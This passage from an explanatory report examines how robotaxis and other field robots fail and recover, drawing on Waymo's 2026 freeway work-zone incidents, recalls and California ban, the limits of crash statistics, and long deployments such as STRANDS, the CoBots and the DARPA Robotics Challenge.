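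Narrowing the operating limits works only if the company knows where the excluded conditions are. A car can avoid a closure that the road authority has announced, but it will miss one that a crew set up an hour ago unless somebody reports it or the car recognises the cones, which is the ability that had failed. Keeping the cars off all freeways doesn't require knowing where the closures are, but the company gives up much more business. In comments carried by WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman said that robotaxi companies need freeways to reach airports, which are a large part of the market.

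The DMV imposed that wider restriction on 11 November, calling the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering work zones where people were present. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the agency cited two incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered a work zone, which CBS News places on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

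The second incident was a different kind of failure, in which the robotaxi treated patrol cars running a *traffic break* as something to get around. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during these breaks, the cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass and crews can clear the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A general rule, such as never overtaking a police car that is weaving with its lights on, could have prevented the failure without a detailed model of traffic breaks.

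Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets on the day of the ban and continued testing with trained people behind the wheel. It said the recent work-zone incidents in California had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo provides evidence that the cars can handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's two November recalls each covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. When Waymo announced them, it was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

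### Failures that come in groups

The freeway entries were clustered. Of the 24 in the table, 15 happened on three days, and if the eight in the third row include the three cars of 5 November, 18 happened on four days. Clustering is likely because the cars run identical software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next probably will too.

When failures cluster, the company can also prevent some of them by blocking a stretch of road for the rest of the fleet after one car enters a closed lane there. On 18 May, this could have prevented up to six more entries, if the cars used the same stretch and did not arrive almost together. But the company has to learn of the first entry. A car that has misclassified a closed lane as open won't report a problem, so the warning may have to come from a passenger, a road worker or a separate program that compares the car's path with the positions of the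 cones.

The grouping also makes repairs harder to evaluate. Eight entries in 37 days is one every four or five days. To be 95% confident that a repair had cut this rate to a tenth, Waymo would need about 139 days of similar driving without an entry, by the calculation used earlier for fatal crashes. If the entries come in groups, the test has to be longer because there are fewer independent events to learn from. A few weeks without an entry after an update are therefore only weak evidence that it worked.

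### Setting off again too soon

A car can also stop correctly and then resume at the wrong moment. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises Waymo's other November recall notice, 26E087, which describes a crash on 8 May 2026. An officer directing traffic by hand signalled a robotaxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

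The software appears to have treated the order to stop as valid only while the officer was in view. A person would remember the order and wait for a signal to go. To do the same, a car has to store the condition that ends each stop. For a hand signal, that condition is a new signal or clear evidence that the officer has left. Losing sight of the officer shouldn't count, because a passing bus can block the view.

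Waymo's cars have made a similar mistake at school buses. American drivers must generally wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had finished its stop. Waymo had already updated the software when it filed the notice in December 2025. But in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

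Flooded roads caused a different kind of failure, in which the car began the right response but didn't complete it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall says the software could let a car slow down and then drive into the water instead of stopping. As interim measures, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps. In May, according to CBS News, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the interim measures had not been enough.

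### Repairing a whole fleet

After a crash, a robotaxi company can change how every car in its fleet drives, whereas among human drivers usually only those involved change how they drive. Waymo updated all 3,871 vehicles in the June recall within two weeks, and no owner had to visit a garage. The word "recall" is misleading in such cases because the cars may stay in service while they receive new software wirelessly.

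Finding and testing a repair takes much longer than installing it. Six weeks passed between the seven entries on 18 May and the end of the June update. For the crash at the hand-controlled junction, the gap was about six months, from 8 May to 6 November. A company can shorten the dangerous period by restricting where the cars drive until the repair is ready, as Waymo did on freeways.

A software change can also introduce new failures across the fleet. The software weighs each rule against others, as the June notice's reference to misplaced priorities shows. If engineers give work zones more weight, a car may react too little to a lorry drifting towards it. Companies commonly release an update to a small part of the fleet first, which catches frequent problems quickly but is a weak test for rare ones. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to a statement in Freedom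 Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). At that rate, the 11 autumn entries amount to about one in 260,000 trips, although the rate for freeway trips must have been higher. If 5% of the cars received a new version with an equally rare fault, the company would wait about ten weeks on average to see it once. Some faults will therefore appear only after a full release.

The repairs in these cases also tended to be narrower than the problem. Waymo addressed planned closures in April, and the cars drove between cones in May. It improved the recognition of work zones in June, and cars were entering closed lanes again in October. Koopman's argument about heavy tails would explain this pattern if there are many kinds of closure and each repair covers only a few. Another possible explanation is that each repair helped but the cars drove more freeway miles. Deciding between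 the two would require the number of entries into closures per freeway mile before and after each change, but the recall notices give only counts.

### Police, fire crews and road workers

Some robotaxi recoveries depend on public employees who have other work to do. During the traffic break on Interstate 280, an officer swerved in front of the Waymo car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Police also pursued the car carrying Elliot Slade. During the San Francisco blackout, officers were already directing traffic by hand when stopped robotaxis added to the congestion.

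Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. Training helps an officer move a stopped car faster, but it also shifts part of the work to the public. In 2026, California introduced rules that return more of that work to the companies. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also set an electronic boundary around an emergency and order a company to direct its cars out of the area within two minutes, and police can cite the company for a car's traffic violations. The rules also set new standards for remote staff, according to Automotive Fleet.

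These rules would be hardest to meet in an event like the blackout. If the same staff answered both the cars and the fire service, a backlog of requests from cars would delay the emergency calls, so a company needs a separate line for emergency services. A car stuck in a jam can't leave an area within two minutes of an order. The company has to keep cars away before the roads fill up, by acting on the first reports of an outage or a fire instead of waiting to be asked.

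### The crash record and what it leaves out

None of these cases shows that robotaxis crash more than people do. Potter reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the miles its cars have driven without anyone at the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found roughly 65% fewer crashes. These percentages cover different kinds of crash, so they aren't directly comparable. Waymo calculated its own figures, so the institute's finding of fewer crashes is a useful outside check.

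Raw crash counts can mislead because they don't account for how much the cars drive. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), from a trade magazine for truck drivers, reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes on California's public dashboard for the year to 19 November. But Waymo runs far more robotaxis in the state than anyone else, and being involved in a crash doesn't mean causing it. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving the cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the rate per million miles was falling.

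An average over all miles can hide a dangerous minority of them. Suppose robotaxis do 5% of their driving on freeways and have 82% fewer injury crashes than people on other roads, but twice as many on freeways. If people have the same rate on both kinds of road, the fleet's rate relative to theirs is

0.95 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.271

or 73% fewer injury crashes overall. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that Waymo's cars are worse than people on freeways. But an excellent average doesn't rule it out, so regulators need separate figures for each type of road. Companies also withdraw their cars when conditions are at their worst, as Waymo did during the blackout. A fair comparison would have to leave out human driving in those conditions too.

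A larger problem is that crash statistics omit failures that don't cause a crash. They exclude the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes, because nobody was hit, and the stops during the blackout, unless another vehicle ran into a stationary car. They would also omit an incident in which a worker had to jump clear of a robotaxi, like the pedestrian in Dietterich's example of an undetected near miss. Such events matter partly as warnings of future harm and partly because delay can itself be harmful. If a robotaxi blocks a road and delays an ambulance by five minutes, any resulting injury to the patient will appear in hospital records but not in the robotaxi's crash statistics.

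Waymo responded to critics by describing the November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology and saying its data confirms that it is making roads safer. The crash record gives the safety claim considerable support. Waymo also called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is harder to accept because the DMV had already restricted the service once and the same type of failure returned after a repair. Koopman welcomed the ban and said it was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor also quoted by WFTV, said that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers according to the data, but that they often can't understand context.

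To judge how well robotaxis recover as well as how often they crash, regulators would need to know how often the cars stop where they block others, how long they stay there, how many need a person to move them, and how much time emergency crews spend on them, all per million miles. These delays can be measured as readily as crashes, and tracking them would give companies a reason to clear stopped cars from the road as well as to reduce crashes.

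## What long deployments of other robots have shown

Researchers who ran robots in offices, care homes and a disaster contest counted failures that caused no crash, which robotaxi statistics mostly leave out. Most of the detailed counts come from robots built before 2016, so the failure rates are out of date, but the reasons the robots failed and the changes their designers made are still useful.

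### Hardware that breaks within hours

Early field robots broke down often. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) reported a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours in the field. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined 10 studies of 15 models of ground robot used by soldiers or in urban search and rescue. One study covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests.

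In an earlier two-year record, 13 robots averaged 8 hours between failures and were available less than 50% of the time. These figures imply that they took more than 8 hours, on average, to return to service. The vehicle itself caused 42% of the field robots' failures, and software cannot replace broken parts.

The two-legged robots at the DARPA Robotics Challenge were no sturdier. DARPA, an American military research agency, held the final in June 2015. Robots had an hour to drive a car, open a door, cut through a wall and do other tasks that might arise after a disaster. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who had competed with an Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics, reviewed the teams' own reports in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* They put the Atlas's mean time between failures at hours or, at most, days. They couldn't repair it themselves, so they often ran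 it with broken parts.

The robot's two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. The team had planned to hold the drill with two hands, which was more reliable than using one hand when both arms worked, and later called this a big mistake. Suppose each forearm works 70% of the time, independently of the other. A two-handed method is then available 49% of the time, and a one-handed method that can use either arm is available 91% of the time. If the one-handed method succeeds in more than about 54% of attempts, it will complete more tasks than even a perfect two-handed method.

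### Getting unstuck

Sometimes a robot is working properly and only needs a way out. *The Office Marathon* (Marder-Eppstein, Berger and colleagues, 2010) describes how the PR2, a wheeled robot with arms, drove 26.2 miles (42 kilometres) around an office in about 30 hours. People crowded round it and sometimes cornered it on purpose.

The PR2's main sensor for tables and chairs was a tilting laser that took about three seconds to sweep the space ahead. Between sweeps, the robot had to remember obstacles it could no longer see. If people surrounded it and then left, it could remain trapped by obstacles that existed only in its memory. When it found no path to its goal, it worked through a list of recovery behaviours:

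1. Forget every obstacle outside a square of 6 by 6 metres around the robot, and go back to the original map there.
2. Turn on the spot to look again.
3. Forget every obstacle except those within the robot's own turning circle.
4. Turn on the spot again.
5. Give up on the goal.

Forgetting obstacles is risky because the robot may forget a table that is still there along with people who have left. The robot therefore forgets distant obstacles first, since it can't hit them immediately, and looks around after each reset.

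The recovery routine began only if the route planner found no path, so it didn't start when the robot got stuck at a half-closed door. The planner treated the robot as a circle and kept sending it through the gap, but the motion controller used the robot's true outline and couldn't follow the route. The robot stayed stuck until its time ran out and it received another goal. It had no general way to detect that it was stuck, because a check based on its wheels gave too many false alarms. Marder-Eppstein and colleagues don't report how often the robot used each recovery behaviour, so the run is good evidence for the whole system but not for any single step.

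In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) counted their robots' recoveries from failures. They placed wheeled robots in a security company's office in England and a care home in Vienna, where the robots checked fire doors, guided visitors and gave information to residents. A monitor tracked each movement and selected a response based on the type of failure. The counts below are from 2015.

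| Failure | Response | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something presses the bumper | Ask people nearby to push the robot clear | 325 | 54% |
| The robot finds no path | Wait and retry, reverse along the path it came by, or ask for help | 1,700 | 42% |
| The robot is stuck on carpet | Command more speed from the motors | 263 | 6% |

An attempt counted as successful if no other failure followed within a minute or a metre. If a robot waited, then reversed, and got free only with a passer-by's help, that would count as two failed attempts and one success. The robots therefore escaped from a larger share of incidents than these percentages suggest, though sometimes with help. After a bumper press, they always needed a person, because a safety switch cut the power to the wheels. The carpet routine, which repeated the same movement with more effort, rarely worked.

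Hawes and colleagues also tried to prevent repeat failures. The robots recorded how long each stretch of a route took and whether they got through, then chose routes using predictions from these records for the time of day. The reasoning is the same as in the choice between roads with and without spare tyres, except that the robot learns the risks from its own trips.

The CoBots, armless robots at Carnegie Mellon University that asked people to press lift buttons, were more cautious. Their planner assumed that only people could block a corridor, so the robots stopped and asked to be excused instead of looking for another way. In *The 1,000-km Challenge*, Biswas and Veloso (2016) concluded that this was more reliable over the long term than giving the robots more freedom, despite longer waits. A robot that keeps sidestepping may eventually hit a glass wall that its sensors can't detect.

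Somebody once blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes, and a CoBot stopped and emailed the researchers for help. The person had probably put the boxes there because of the noise the robots made passing their office, so the researchers made the robots pass it more slowly. A better route planner would have got the robot past the boxes that day, but it would not have reduced the noise.

### Weeks without an expert

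A robot that recovers from small failures all day can still stop for good when a program crashes. Hawes and colleagues measured *total system lifetime*, the time a robot stays available before it has a failure it can't recover from or needs unplanned help from an expert. Help that someone on site can easily give doesn't end this period. Because a robot could achieve a long lifetime by doing nothing, they also measured *autonomy percentage*, the share of permitted working time that the robot spends on tasks.

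| Deployment | Runs | Total time | Longest run | Autonomy percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 18 | 20 days 19 hours | 7 days 3 hours | 39% |
| Office, 2014 | 18 | 21 days | 6 days 19 hours | 18% |
| Care home, 2015 | 5 | 27 days 8 hours | 15 days 6 hours | 54% |
| Office, 2015 | 2 | 35 days 3 hours | 28 days | 51% |

The average run length rose from about 28 hours in 2014 to about 214 hours in 2015. In 2014, most of the failures that ended runs were crashes and deadlocks in the project's own software. For 2015, the researchers applied much the same ideas as recovery-oriented computing. They wrote components that could start and stop separately, relaunched any that crashed, and restarted those whose output slowed down. They also ran most components only when the robot needed them. The robot corrected its estimated position every time it returned to its charging station,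 so errors could build up only between charges.

In *Sobi*, Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021) used a similar method on a robot guide, with a monitor that restores individual components. The robot patrolled 66.6 kilometres in a 16-day indoor deployment and charged itself between patrols. Neither project tested its robot with the restarts switched off, so it is uncertain how much the restarts contributed.

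Of the seven STRANDS runs in 2015, one ended when a decorator switched the robot off, two ended because of bugs in the project's own software, and four ended because of faults in hardware or in software from outside the project. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. Over the same two deployments, the robots recovered from navigation failures 900 times, or about 14 times a day. Any of those failures might have ended a run if the robot had stayed stuck until its battery ran down.

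### Mistakes by operators

Human helpers also make mistakes. Between May 2011 and November 2014, four CoBots travelled 1,006 kilometres in 3,199 deployments. Operators had to correct a robot's estimated position in 196 of these, or 6%. More than 80% of the corrections came within the first half kilometre, and Biswas and Veloso attribute this largely to operators who had entered the starting position inaccurately.

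The corrections weren't always right either. Of the 222 corrections, 26 followed an earlier one in the same deployment, usually within half a kilometre, so up to 12% may have failed to solve the problem. Biswas and Veloso believe that even an operator often finds it hard to tell a lost robot exactly where it is.

A localisation method introduced in February 2014 used unmapped objects, such as chairs, as temporary reference points. On the floors where the old and new methods could be compared, the average distance between corrections rose from 4.79 to 8.13 kilometres. Some of this gain could be due to more experienced operators, since the new method came last. But on one floor, where the robots saw mostly furniture that wasn't on the map, the distance rose from 0.62 to 4.42 kilometres, as one would expect if the method itself helped.

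Operators mattered even more at the DARPA contest, where they directed the robots from a distance. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a *reset*, in which people physically rescued the robot. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast, but the teams' reports showed that hurrying caused operators to make mistakes. The reports were voluntary and came from the people who had made the mistakes, so they are more useful for identifying causes than for measuring how common each one was.

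The review therefore recommends work on the operator's controls, including ways to undo mistakes, as the cheapest way to improve the robots. It also describes a failure that better controls could not have prevented. On the second day, Atkeson's team lost its link to the robot for at least six minutes while the robot stood in front of the stairs. The team could easily have programmed the robot to continue on its own, but had not expected to lose communication there.

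Teams practised on copies of the course but still ran into surprises. The winning team, KAIST, had trouble because the drill bit at the contest was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Three other teams had software bugs that extensive testing had missed.

### Falling and getting up

Gizmag reports that a robot that fell at the contest had to stand up by itself or take a ten-minute penalty. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. According to Atkeson and colleagues, Atlas was too top-heavy and its arms were too weak for it to get up. They argue that designers have to plan from the start for surviving a fall and getting up, because these abilities are hard to add to a finished robot.

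The exception was CHIMP, a four-limbed robot from Carnegie Mellon University. *Developing a Robust Disaster Response Robot* attributes this to its sturdy construction and the skill of its remote operator. *Robot Finishes Third In DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Spice, 2015) reports that CHIMP completed all eight tasks in 55 minutes and 15 seconds. A ten-minute penalty would have pushed it past the one-hour limit, unless getting up took more than about five minutes.

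Atkeson's team tried to detect a fall early enough to prevent it. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues (2015), in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, describe a warning based on where the robot's weight is heading:

corrected capture point = x + v√(z/g) + Δ

Here x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, v is its speed, z is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The term Δ accounts for outside forces. A horizontal push F on a robot of mass m adds Fz/(mg). If the corrected capture point gets too close to the edge of the area under and between the feet, the robot may fall.

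For example, a 150-kilogram robot might have its centre of mass 1 metre high, 3 centimetres behind the middle of its feet and moving backwards at 10 centimetres per second. The speed adds 3.2 centimetres to the 3-centimetre offset. If the robot is also pushing on a wall with 80 newtons, the reaction adds another 5.4, for a total of 11.6 centimetres. With a safety limit of 10 centimetres, the robot would raise an alarm although its centre of mass has barely moved.

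When the alarm sounded, the robot stopped what it was doing but kept balancing. On the second day, a forearm failed during the drilling task, which wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The robot stopped moving, and the operator recovered it. On the first day, operators noticed a bad step on rough ground and stopped the robot with one foot across two concrete blocks, then worked out how to continue.

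The team scored 14 of 16 points over both days and was the only one to attempt every task without a fall or a reset. Its robot took four seconds per step, which allowed it to pause at any point. Stopping a robot in the middle of a fast stride to prevent a fall could cause one.

### How the measure changes the ranking

These projects used different measures of reliability, and the choice of measure can change which robot looks more reliable. The invented log below covers a week in which two delivery robots were each supposed to work for 50 hours.

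| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures it recovered from alone | 36, at 5 minutes each | 0 |
| Failures that needed a person | 4, at 2 hours each | 10, at 15 minutes each |
| Hours worked | 39 | 47.5 |
| Hours worked per failure | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Hours worked per intervention | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| Share of scheduled time worked without help | 78% | 95% |

Robot B fails less often and works for more of the week, but Robot A needs human help less than half as often. Part of the difference comes from the building and its staff. If every intervention took t hours for both robots, Robot A would lose 3 + 4t hours and Robot B 10t, so Robot B would work longer only if help took less than half an hour. A hospital with staff in every corridor might therefore choose Robot B, while Robot A would suit a warehouse that is empty at night.

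Real deployments can also rank differently depending on the measure. Of the two STRANDS deployments in 2015, the office deployment had longer runs, but the care home deployment had a slightly higher autonomy percentage. Comparing projects is harder still. The CoBots needed a position correction about every 4.5 kilometres or 5.8 hours, while a STRANDS run ended about every 2.7 kilometres or 58 hours. The CoBots do better by distance and the STRANDS robots by time, because the CoBots spent much more of their recorded running time driving. The two projects also counted different events, since the CoBot figure leaves out calls for help at a lift.

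Whether a robot ran "without human intervention" depends on what counts as intervention. Marder-Eppstein and colleagues used the phrase for the PR2's marathon, although people plugged the robot in when it emailed that its battery was low. This hardly matters in an office with people around, but the robot could not have finished the run in an empty building.

### Counting help on delivery robots

Reports on delivery robots often count completed trips, which is a poor measure of recovery. Carey (2022), in *Pilot results*, describes trials of pavement robots in four American cities and counties, with 3,000 completed trips and no reported safety incidents involving pedestrians. If reporting was complete and the trips were independent, this rules out a rate above about one incident per 1,000 trips with 95% confidence. But the count leaves out trips the robots abandoned and doesn't show how many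 they completed only because a person rescued them. Carey also reports that the design and upkeep of streets may limit larger deployments.

Small studies of deliveries also leave a lot of uncertainty. *Charting Nurse Led Innovation*, an account of delivery robots at the American health provider ChristianaCare, describes a study in which nurses observed 89 deliveries. It reports that door sensors and lift access can affect the robots' reliability and speed. Even if none of those deliveries had needed help, the true share needing help could still have been as high as one in 30.

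Neither figure is an intervention rate. The 2026 Recova tests came closer by recording that people controlled the robots for 11% of one session, but those tests took place in a laboratory with developers present to teach the robots. To compare current warehouse, farm or humanoid robots, a buyer would need the hours worked, the number of trips attempted, and a log of each time a person helped and for how long. The log should include remote help, because someone may be steering a robot from elsewhere.

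### Lessons that recur

The most frequent failures are not always the ones that end a deployment. The STRANDS robots got stuck many times a day, but software bugs and hardware faults ended most of their runs. At the DARPA contest, the Atlas robot's broken forearms limited which methods its team could use. As robots get better at freeing themselves, a larger share of the remaining stoppages will need a technician or a software repair, so how quickly people respond will matter more.

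Operators caused many failures in both the CoBot trials and the DARPA contest, even though the robots relied on them for recovery. A robot can guard against this by checking an operator's correction before acting on it. For example, if an operator tells the robot it is in a particular corridor, it can compare the walls it detects with the map and ask again if they don't match.

Several teams also made recovery easier by limiting what the robot did. The CoBots kept to set corridors, the STRANDS robots had areas they could not enter, and Atkeson's team walked slowly. The PR2 is a partial counterexample because it completed its marathon with settings that guaranteed only 3 centimetres of clearance from obstacles. None of these projects tested the same robot with and without its limits, so they don't show how much the limits improved reliability.

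Other lessons each rest on a single project. Only STRANDS planned routes from a record of its own failures, and it did not report how often the robots would have got stuck without this planning. The evidence for freezing before a fall comes from one team's slow-walking robot, in practice runs and at the contest. CHIMP's recovery showed that a large robot could get up after a fall during a contest, but one success is weak evidence that it could do so reliably.
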